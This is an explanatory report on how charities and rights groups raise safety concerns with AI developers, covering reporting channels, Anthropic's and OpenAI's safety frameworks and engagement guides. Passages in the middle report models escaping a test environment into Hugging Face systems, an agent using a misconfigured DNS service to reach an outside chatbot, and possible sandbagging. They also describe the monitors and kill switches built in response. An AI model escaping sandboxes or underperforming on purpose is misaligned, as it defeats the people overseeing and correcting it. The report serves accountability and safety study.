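# How civil-society groups raise safety concerns with AI developers

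## Who raises concerns, who receives them and what a safety framework is

Civil-society organisations, such as charities, rights groups and nonprofit evaluators, are independent of government and business and act for a community or a public cause. Some of them learn that an AI system is causing harm before the company behind it does. For example, several callers to a helpline charity might describe the same chatbot giving them dangerous answers about self-harm. The counsellors might write down what they hear but find that nobody at the charity knows whom to tell.

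Child Helpline International (2026), a network of more than 150 helplines, has written guidelines for roughly this case. When a child mentions a chatbot, counsellors should note the platform, reconstruct the conversation as closely as they can in the child's words, and record whether the AI gave harmful instructions. Each helpline should also name one person to handle AI-related queries and set clear steps for reporting harmful outputs. The recipient is a developer, meaning a company that trains AI models or builds products on them and can change how they behave. A channel is any regular route by which an outside group's concern reaches someone at a developer who can act on it.

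### The outside groups and what they know

A developer may have the transcript of a chatbot conversation, but service charities hear from the person afterwards. Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, reports that the Irish text service has noticed more young people being referred by chatbots, and that they arrive more distressed and take longer to calm. Some referrals do good. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse*, callers have told NAPAC, a British charity for adult survivors of childhood abuse, that ChatGPT directed them to seek help. Neither charity can count the people whom a chatbot failed to refer, but outside researchers can test for such failures. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, described new research in which chatbots recognised distress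 well but frequently did not point users to help.

Charities also learn why people turn to chatbots, which usage logs do not record. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a briefing from the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans, drew on a panel of people with lived experience. They said that chatbots are always available, feel private and less judgmental, and cost less than therapy, but worried that a chatbot might miss a crisis or misread its urgency.

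Child-safety groups see cases that never become complaints. Child Helpline International warns that children may not report AI-generated intimate images of themselves, out of shame or because they do not recognise them as abuse, so a low number of complaints to a developer is weak evidence that few children are affected. The groups' own counts also need careful interpretation. NSPCC's *Childline counselling sessions about online child sexual abuse rise by 36%* reports more than 4,321 sessions about online harms in the year to March 2026, up 30%. That figure covers all kinds of online harm, and sessions can rise because more children seek help or because more are harmed.

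Rights groups consider people who are affected by a product without having signed up for it. When Amsterdam developed "scan bikes", which photograph public spaces for an image-recognition system, passers-by had no way to give feedback through the system. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which worked with the city on public engagement, argues in *Meaningful involvement of civil society in the AI lifecycle* that developers typically consult such people only once the product exists. The remedy is called stakeholder involvement, which means asking people affected by a system, or groups that speak for them, to inform or share decisions about it.

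Campaigners understand public opinion and know how to put pressure on companies. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, AI safety advocates historically played an "inside game" by taking jobs in laboratories, governments and think tanks. Newer groups such as PauseAI organise protests, and one activist held a week-long hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Some campaigners distrust the inside game because of "safetywashing", in which a laboratory uses its ties to safety advocates to look responsible without changing what it does. The same worry applies to any channel that depends on cooperation with developers.

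Nonprofit evaluators can turn a concern into an evaluation, a repeatable test of a model with set inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. One such nonprofit, METR, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR among the outside bodies that have tested the company's Claude models, along with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last two do similar work but are government bodies, not civil-society organisations.

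### Inside the developer

A helpline that reaches a developer could be dealing with any of six teams. Public policy staff, who deal with legislators, regulators and campaign groups, are often the easiest to meet but cannot change a model. Lawyers can delay a launch or insist on a warning, usually to limit liability. Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules of use. Product teams control what surrounds the model, such as age checks, banners and reporting buttons. Evaluation teams test the model and can supply evidence for delaying a release, but only the model training teams change the model itself.

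Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how one company combines these jobs. Its Safeguards team writes the usage policy, tests models against it before release and enforces it afterwards. If harmful outputs turn up, the team can go to the fine-tuning staff, who may update the reward model (a second model that scores answers during training, so that the main model learns to give higher-scoring ones). Another option is to adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployed model receives before each conversation. Automated classifiers offer a quicker repair that requires neither change, because they monitor live conversations and can insert extra instructions to steer a reply. Each of these is a safeguard, a measure that lowers a risk. The choice among them matters to an outside group because a system prompt can change quickly but governs only the product that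 uses it, whereas retraining takes longer and carries over into other products built on the same model.

Anthropic consults ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to people who mention self-harm, and Anthropic's Safeguards team passes the advice to the training team. Most groups have no such standing relationship, and a sympathetic contact at a developer may have little say in its decisions. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) asked 130 AI practitioners who determines the scope of stakeholder involvement on their projects. The most common answer was the developer team (44%), followed by senior executives and the legal team (35% each). Only 14% named an ethics owner. Most respondents came from a paid survey panel and worked in many industries, so the figures describe commercial AI work broadly and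 may not hold at the few companies that train the largest models.

### Seven kinds of channel

Four questions separate the channels. Who may use it? Who answers? What can change as a result? Does anyone publish the outcome?

In a joint design project, a developer and outside groups work on a product together, ideally before its purpose is settled. An advisory council is a standing group of outside experts who give a company non-binding advice. A priority reporting line lets approved organisations report harmful content ahead of the ordinary queue. A flaw report is a structured notice that an AI system behaves in an unsafe or unintended way, with enough detail to reproduce the behaviour, and a bounty is a standing offer to pay for such reports. A group can also test a product as an ordinary customer would and publish its findings. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like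 access to a developer's models, documents or staff. Regulators and courts can also receive concerns, and they have legal power to compel actions that others can only request.

| Channel | Who may use it | Who answers | What can change | Is the outcome public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint design project | Groups the partners choose | Product team | The design, if work starts early | Sometimes, as a case report |
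| Advisory council | Invited experts | Policy or trust and safety staff | Rules and plans, at the company's discretion | Seldom in detail |
| Priority reporting line | Approved organisations | Trust and safety staff | A piece of content or an account, occasionally a rule | Usually totals only |
| Flaw report or bounty | Anyone, or invited testers | Security or safety staff | One faulty behaviour | Mostly up to the company |
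| Published outside test | Anyone with access to the product | Nobody is obliged to | Whatever publicity can move | Yes |
| Embedded evaluator | A few assessors under contract | Evaluation staff and senior managers | Risk assessments, safeguards, release decisions | Often, within agreed limits |
| Regulator or court | Whoever the law allows | Company lawyers | Whatever the law can compel | Rulings usually, settlements often not |

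These are typical answers, and individual programmes vary. The voluntary channels that are easiest to enter tend to come with the fewest commitments from the company. Anthropic runs private bug bounties through the platform HackerOne and gives users an email address for safety issues. A private bounty admits only the testers a company invites, which rules out most charities. Any user can write to the email address, but offering an open address does not commit a company to handling messages in any particular way.

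Civil-society groups can test an AI product and publish the results without the developer's permission. For the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026), a tester talked to companion chatbots while posing as someone taking antidepressants. The chatbots at first discouraged stopping the medication abruptly. Later, two of the characters supported a taper under the chatbot's supervision and supplied personalised plans, and one encouraged the tester to disregard their doctor. Publishing such findings can embarrass a company into fixing the problem, but the company can also leave them unanswered.

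### Safety frameworks and behaviour documents

A safety framework is a developer's published document setting out which severe risks it tests for, what safeguards each level of risk requires and who decides on release. Companies also use names such as "Frontier AI Framework". The *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025 update) counted at least twelve companies with a framework, more than double the number at the start of that year. It described the contents as tests and measures that developers "intend to implement", so a published framework does not show that staff follow it.

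Most frameworks use capability thresholds. The company names an ability that would make a model severely dangerous, tests for it, and commits to adding stronger safeguards if a model comes close. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that the most common subjects were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The threats it lists for twelve companies do not include self-harm or emotional dependence, though Cohere's entry includes child sexual exploitation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) looked at company policies more broadly and judged that they cover dependence and self-harm only in part. It also judged that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not cover them at all.

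A behaviour document sets out a developer's rules or principles for how its model should respond to users. OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. The helpline's complaint falls under this kind of document. If the charity cites the safety framework instead, its letter may go to people who work on weapons and hacking, and they can truthfully reply that the framework does not apply. A group's concern about advice on growing pathogens does fall under the safety framework, because it bears on whether the company should release the model at all.

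A group should state which version of a document it is citing, because a clause may be removed within months. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework in February 2026, two more versions in April, another in May, and version 3.4 after that.

### Uptake and independence

This report judges every channel by two measures. The first is uptake, which means a change in a product, rule, test or decision that someone can trace to an outside concern. Meetings do not count. Anthropic gives a small example of uptake in its account of its safeguards. During the 2024 US election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, on when Claude might give out-of-date information. It then added a banner sending users to a voting-information service. Anthropic named the group, and users could see the change.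 Samaritans writes that it has supported "a range of platforms" on their chatbots. That work may have done more good than a banner, but an outsider cannot tell which platform changed what.

An evaluator's independence involves money, access and publication. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Charitable grants have met part of the need for other funding, but Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls them unpredictable and proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund. The money would still come from industry, but an evaluator would have less to fear from offending any one company.

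How much evaluators can find depends on their access to the model. Most use the same interface as ordinary customers and see only the model's inputs and outputs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cites METR's caution that its preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 could not rule out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Companies that grant deeper access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

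These parts of independence can conflict. The Consumer Federation of America could publish as it pleased but saw only what a customer sees, while an embedded evaluator sees far more, on terms the company has agreed to. Companies have real reasons for setting terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, written for an industry body of leading developers, treats outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims and supplement in-house expertise "where appropriate", with security as a condition. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential and want auditors to see them under strict safeguards, though several of the paper's writers work for organisations that could expect to do such audits. Officials have not settled the standard either, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (June 2026) asked experts what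 independence and qualifications an external evaluator should have.

### Why some evidence counts for more

A company's account of its own consultation is good evidence that a process exists, because insiders know what they set up. But it is weak evidence that the process worked, because the company chooses which episodes to tell and has a strong incentive to leave out advice it ignored. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a similar complaint about testing from Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence. She said in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

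Outside evidence also has weaknesses. A helpline's case notes record real harm but come only from people who made contact, so they cannot show how common the harm is. Samaritans warns that safeguards can weaken during long conversations, and the Consumer Federation's tester saw this happen, which lends the warning some support from a quite different method. But Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same model can answer the same question differently by chance. A single bad conversation therefore cannot show whether the fault appears once in two attempts or once in a thousand.

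A repeated test can answer that, provided the testers publish enough for others to check. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to disclose enough for readers to judge a test's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to replicate it. If the helpline in the opening example could show the same dangerous answer in, say, 30 of 100 runs, the developer could try to reproduce it and run the same 100 prompts again after a fix. The helpline would still need to record the date and model version, since an update can change the answers.

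## What company documents say about putting a safety framework into practice

In early August 2026, while OpenAI was preparing to release a model called Astra, it found signs that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided. The company's written rules then governed what staff tested, which training they stopped and who could approve a release. The core of those rules is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

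OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said the revision would connect its safeguards across training and release. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), most of the framework's wording goes back to 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. Version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be the latest full text, but OpenAI has put newer rules in separate posts, so anyone citing the framework should also check those from August, September and November 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under Californian and European law and, according to OpenAI, applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to them.

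### Who decides, and what they write

At Anthropic, the central role is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who puts the policy into effect, approves training and release decisions jointly with the chief executive, and receives reports of breaches. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above them both. The Trust helps choose the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

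OpenAI assigns the review to a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and the leadership decides. A Safety and Security Committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees the process.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Set a threshold | Chief executive and Officer propose, board approves: a new policy version | Leadership: a new framework version |
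| Test the model | In-house specialists: evidence for the Risk Report | Preparedness staff: Capabilities Report |
| Choose safeguards | In-house specialists: safeguards section of the Risk Report | Safety, security and research teams: Safeguards Report |
| Review | Colleagues, sometimes outsiders: comments on the draft | Safety Advisory Group: a recommendation |
| Decide | Chief executive and Officer: approved Risk Report | Leadership: a release decision |
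| Tell the public | Risk Report with redactions | System card, a summary of test results |
| Handle a breach | Officer or another executive: written findings and quarterly updates to the board | Security, safety and research teams: incident report |

### From a feared harm to a threshold

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions a risk must meet for OpenAI to track it. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to repair. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement.

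Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open a new route to severe harm, and it needs safeguards while still in development. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Critical as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

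Anthropic's safety framework has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new weapon. The third threshold concerns AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth concerns AI that automates research, especially AI research.

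These definitions leave a lot to judgement. "Significantly help" has no number attached, and Anthropic has had to keep revising the parts it tried to make exact. One way to cross the research threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its earlier pace, with automation plausibly causing much of the doubling. Anthropic reworded this part in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that level progress would not count, even if progress stayed level only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown elsewhere. So Anthropic defines the limit that its own models must not cross without safeguards, although outsiders can follow each revision in its change log.

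Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could use to change many people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had removed a similar category five months earlier.

### Testing the model

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities. That possibility was enough to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, such as the ability to execute code. Staff then ran more evaluations, and on 1 September the company announced that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold.

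Anthropic does not commit to a fixed list of tests. It writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. According to the change log for the 2024 version of its framework, the most accurate tests changed so often that it was impractical for the board to approve them in advance. Staff therefore have to argue from the best evidence available at the time. This lets them adopt a better test as soon as one exists, including one built by an outside group. But a biosecurity charity cannot examine next year's test beforehand and point out if it is too easy.

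METR found that companies commonly say in their policies that they intend to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, because a weak test can make a model look safer than it is.

### Safeguards and the argument for them

Because a Critical model needs safeguards during development, Astra's rating affected its training as well as its release. OpenAI was already responding to a July incident in which its models got out of a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August, and many Astra jobs were waiting for engineers to move them into more isolated environments.

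OpenAI also built a monitoring system that works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The system pages the safety, security and research teams about any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

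The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases to show that their safeguards are good enough, rather than just list them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so its present documents may fall well short of that standard.

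Anthropic writes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff describe the possible routes to catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. A new model does not automatically require a full report, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly.

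The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer structure of the 2025 version but criticized its safeguard sections for mostly not specifying how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. On that reading, OpenAI could technically comply with the framework using safeguards it only hopes are adequate.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, says that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3 moved the most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic now writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some cases, for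 example if it has built a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no rival is close. In other cases it would "strongly consider pausing". The argument about rivals is serious, but the change gives outside groups less leverage, because in most situations they can no longer cite the policy to demand a pause, only an explanation.

OpenAI was the one that paused in August. According to Axios, Anthropic believes its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause.

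### Reviews before each wider use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards.

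During research, the model runs in closed environments without internet access, because OpenAI does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. When employees start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can spot bad intentions in its reasoning. Public release adds users who will try to misuse the model, so OpenAI first runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models and publishes a system card. Both rounds of testing are finished by the time a charity reads the launch announcement.

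On 28 September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The quoted statement doesn't specify a threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell what rule the model failed.

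At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on the Risk Report and any release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are normally told afterwards, but they must explicitly approve the decision if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable anyway. This adds a check on the argument that a company has most reason to use when it is competing with others.

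### When a safeguard fails

OpenAI paused work on its strongest models again after a leak on 20 September. During training, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) was doing an information-search exercise when it found a badly configured DNS service, which matches internet names to addresses. The agent used the service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The pause covered training and evaluation and lasted until 1 October, while the company investigated and added two independent blocks.

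OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss a highest-priority alert or pause the activity. If the September alert had that rating, the response was much slower than the rule allowed.

In November the company introduced Control Room, a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room fails, research jobs on frontier models also stop producing output. The system removes the technical part of a delay like the one in September, but it does not help staff decide sooner, and most of the September delay came after a person had started checking.

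After a public release, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for people misusing its models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, sometimes by linking evidence from several accounts. If a safeguard fails, staff investigate even when nobody was harmed, and the company discloses the failure where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose disclosure, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally when it disclosed the six incidents.

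Anthropic's breach procedure covers noncompliance with the policy itself. Staff can report suspected noncompliance, anonymously if they wish, to the Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to the Officer. The company must investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report from retaliation and give the board quarterly updates. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly, but telling the public is optional. Weakening a safeguard is not necessarily a breach, because Anthropic must either follow the practices it described in a Risk Report or track and report noteworthy departures from them.

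### Where an outside concern can enter

Most opportunities for outside groups to take part are by invitation. Anthropic will "usually" ask "trusted external parties" for feedback on a draft Risk Report, but it chooses them and the policy gives no way to apply. Formal reviewers have a stronger position because they receive the report nearly complete, have 30 days to comment in public, and may criticise Anthropic's conduct as well as its reasoning. They must have experience testing for dangerous capabilities, have no financial interest in Anthropic and be approved by the Trust, so a specialist evaluator could qualify but a helpline could not.

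Anthropic has to arrange such a review only when a report both covers a model past the research threshold and has redactions that remove information a reasonable safety researcher would need. The Trust can also request one at any time. This could help an outside group with a well-founded concern, but no clause gives outsiders a way to petition the Trust.

OpenAI also selects its outside testers, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations with a closer role. Its legal framework may allow more groups to raise concerns. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that feedback from end users can trigger OpenAI's incident procedure, as can automated monitoring and warnings from staff. In principle, any charity with an account could submit such feedback. However, the framework covers catastrophic and systemic risks, so OpenAI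 may not pursue a report of a single bad conversation. Blockport also mentions outside experts who advise OpenAI's internal safety groups.

Neither company's documents provide for a public comment period. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Officer propose changes to the policy, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text no later than the day it takes effect. Outsiders may therefore see a change only when it is final. For now, OpenAI's rewrite offers them a better chance of being heard, because the company wrote in August that it intends "to involve external organizations" as its approach develops, though it did not say which ones or when. A group that wants a say has good reason to ask before OpenAI settles the text, and it can quote that statement in its request.

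Outside groups can also raise concerns indirectly, through employees. At least 200 people at Anthropic must receive the complete Risk Report, and they can object if the public version hides something important. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. An employee who takes an outside group's evidence seriously can therefore do a lot with it, but only if it shows that the company may be breaking its policy, and dangerous advice about self-harm usually doesn't break that policy.

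### Harms that the frameworks leave out

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers self-harm, discrimination or abuse. The company acknowledges that the policy focuses on catastrophic risks, and it refers other concerns to its usage policy and its research on the effects of AI on society.

OpenAI's five conditions exclude the same harms less directly. The risk that a chatbot gives dangerous answers to people in crisis would probably fail the condition that harm be sudden or impossible to repair, because the injuries would come one at a time and the company could correct the model once it learned of them. The risk is still plausible and measurable, and rare failures in a product as popular as ChatGPT could add up to thousands of injuries. Discrimination also builds up through many separate decisions. Concerns of this kind go to the people who write the Model Spec and usage policies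 or who run product safety. OpenAI posted an updated Model Spec on its *Safety* news page on 29 October 2026 and a community safety report with new protections for teenagers the next day.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had a category for persuasion, with a top threshold for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. In April 2025 the company removed the category, saying such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but argued that OpenAI should still test for it. A year later the company listed harmful manipulation among the risks in its legal framework, as Google DeepMind had already done in its own thresholds. A group worried about mass disinformation can therefore cite OpenAI's legal framework, even though the Preparedness Framework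 no longer tracks the problem.

Which document covers a risk affects when a company acts on it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, after the 2025 change, OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its terms of use and by watching for violations after release. Under the old framework, it had tested for this danger before release, and a bad result could have delayed the model. The same difference in timing applies to the harms that concern groups working on self-harm or abuse. Unless a company adds a pre-release test for these harms, it may not start to act until users have encountered them.

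### How a written rule changes a model

A new sentence in a behaviour document does not affect a model until staff turn it into training examples and tests. Suppose OpenAI added a line to its Model Spec telling the model to give people in crisis the details of a local helpline. Staff, or another model following their instructions, would first write many conversations in which the rule matters. Useful ones include hard cases, such as a person who hints at suicide without using the word, or a novelist writing about a character's death.

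In December 2024 OpenAI researchers described one way of training on such material, called deliberative alignment. A model receives a conversation and the relevant rules, reasons about how the rules apply, and writes an answer. A second model, the grader, also receives the rules and scores the result. The trainers keep the high-scoring examples, delete the rules from the prompts, and train the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules when they aren't in the prompt. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it answers new prompts and the grader's score serves as the reward.

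Anthropic's original method, constitutional AI, dates from 2022. A model wrote an answer, criticised it against a written principle and revised it, and trainers used the revised answers as examples. A model then chose which of two answers better fitted the principles, and trainers used those choices to train a reward model. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026 and explained that Claude helps to write the training material, including relevant conversations, suitable answers and rankings of possible answers. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company also plans to have AI search its development records for training data inconsistent with the constitution.

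Testing requires conversations that the model has never trained on, because otherwise a good score might only reflect memorized answers. Evaluators run the model on these conversations, and a grader or a person scores each reply against the rule. If too many replies fail, staff can add examples, change the scoring or rewrite the rule.

A charity's original concern can get lost in training. A careless grader might accept a reply that gives dangerous instructions and then adds a helpline number. Training can also make the model too cautious, so that it gives crisis numbers to a nurse who asks about a safe dose of medicine. A charity's knowledge may therefore be more useful in the example conversations and scoring guide than in the published rule, which might be a single sentence. The examples and scoring determine what the model learns from that rule.

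### Promises and practice

These documents record promises, and in August 2026 a dispute arose over whether OpenAI still had the team that carried out some of them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said the team still existed. Reading the Preparedness Framework could not settle the matter, because its wording would be the same in either case. Anthropic has promised to commission an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its main procedures, but the check does not cover whether the results were safe.

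## What engagement guides say about turning a concern into engineering work

Anthropic and OpenAI explain little in their safety frameworks about how an outside group's complaint becomes an engineering task. Nonprofits and university researchers have written engagement guides, which advise companies on working with the people their products affect. One of the more thorough is *Framework for Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and SocietyInside, which ran a five-year research programme on trust and governance.

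More than 300 people and groups from civil society, business and public service contributed to the framework. Work began in 2021. After pilots with the chat platform Discord and with the city of Amsterdam on its scan bikes, ECNL revised the text in 2025 to cover large language models. With so many contributors, the framework is a good record of what frustrates people on both sides, but we can't infer from this whether companies that follow it release safer products.

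The framework rests on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which describe how companies should respect people's rights. A company trying to respect rights has to consult anyone it might hurt, including people who never signed up for its product, whereas one that only wants a better product will mostly ask its customers. The principles are not a treaty, so a charity can quote them to a developer but can't sue under them.

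### Purpose, process and impact

The first of the framework's three parts is a shared purpose, an aim that serves the participants or the public as well as the company. "Learn how teenagers talk about self-harm, so that our filter misses less of it" would qualify, but "Show regulators that we consulted" would not. ECNL and SocietyInside say that deciding whether to build the product at all is also a legitimate purpose, and they suggest convening a panel of insiders and outsiders before settling on an aim.

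The second part, a trustworthy process, starts with telling people what the company won't change. It should tell them about any changes it has already ruled out before they agree to take part, so that they can decline. The framework also lists worries that each side tends to keep to itself. Outside groups suspect that they will never learn what happened to their input. Developers worry that the work will take twice as long and that they won't know what to do with the input.

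Next the company decides when to involve people. It should do so wherever they can still change something, from defining the problem and choosing the data to testing and use after release. Early on, though, there is little to show people and the discussion can stay vague. To decide whom to involve, staff work through six questions, such as who cannot easily avoid the product's effects and who has campaigned on the issue. They should start with the people most affected. Once they know whom to involve, they choose a method, such as one-to-one meetings, discussion groups, polls or joint design, often with an independent facilitator. The company should pay participants, both charities and individuals, for their time.

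The third part is visible impact, which has five phases:

1. Get agreement inside the company early, and decide who will respond to the findings and when.
2. Analyse the findings, decide which suggestions to accept, and record the reasons for rejecting the others.
3. Tell participants what changed, what didn't, and why.
4. Let participants react to that answer, and consider their reactions before final deployment.
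5. Evaluate the whole exercise, with participants among the evaluators.

The fourth phase can reveal a misunderstanding in time for the company to correct it. ECNL's *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect* (2025), a short summary, adds that companies should publish their commitments, findings and next steps.

Under these phases, a company may reject advice if it explains why. ECNL set a stricter standard when it announced version 2.0, writing that engagement is meaningful only if it produces concrete outcomes, from changing a product to discontinuing it. By that standard, engagement that ends in a well-reasoned refusal has failed. The stricter standard is closer to uptake, and a charity might ask which standard a developer has in mind before accepting an invitation.

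The framework has two gaps for a group with an urgent complaint. It assumes the company has already decided to engage, so it offers little to a charity whose letters go unanswered. It also describes feedback leading to bug fixes and new features, but gives no method for writing a test or setting a pass mark.

### Champions, sceptics and engineers

ECNL and SocietyInside advise whoever runs the engagement to map colleagues by their influence and their support for the work. Champions have influence and support the work, while major sceptics have influence but don't support it. Facilitators are supportive but have little influence. Minor sceptics lack both influence and enthusiasm, but they can still block a change if there are many of them.

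The advice on sceptics is to find out why they resist before trying to persuade them, and to accept that they may be right. A product manager might fear missing a deadline, or might have seen no evidence that the problem exists. A failure rate might persuade a manager who has seen no evidence, but a moving story about one caller probably won't. Outside groups can also draw a rough version of the map. The friendly policy officer who answers a charity's emails is often a facilitator, so the charity still needs to find out who the champion is.

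According to the framework, many engineers and product staff would like to meet outside groups, but their companies reserve such contact for public policy teams. ECNL and SocietyInside want engineers to have a mandate for these meetings and to receive credit for attending. They quote Lindsey Andersen of Business for Social Responsibility, who explains that the people who run a consultation often don't work on the product, so they lose track of it when the consultation ends and can't tell the charity what happened. An engineer can also explain straight away that one request is easy and another is impossible. Policy staff are still useful in these meetings, since an engineer might promise something the company doesn't intend to do.

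Another guide, the High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit, starts one step earlier. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) explains that teams using the toolkit must first justify using AI at all, and that it includes real cases in which companies decided against it. The toolkit also has the team appoint an officer to oversee complaints. But Hollanek and colleagues cite studies in which practitioners seldom used AI ethics toolkits, partly because academics had written many of them without industry's help, so a developer's staff may never have opened either guide.

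### A worked example

Suppose an eating-disorder charity has 40 accounts from helpline callers who say a chatbot helped them eat dangerously little. The charity, the developer and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The charity removes names and other identifying details and checks that the callers agree to this use of their words. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes recording such consent with each contribution, including whether the developer may use the contribution only for testing or also for training.

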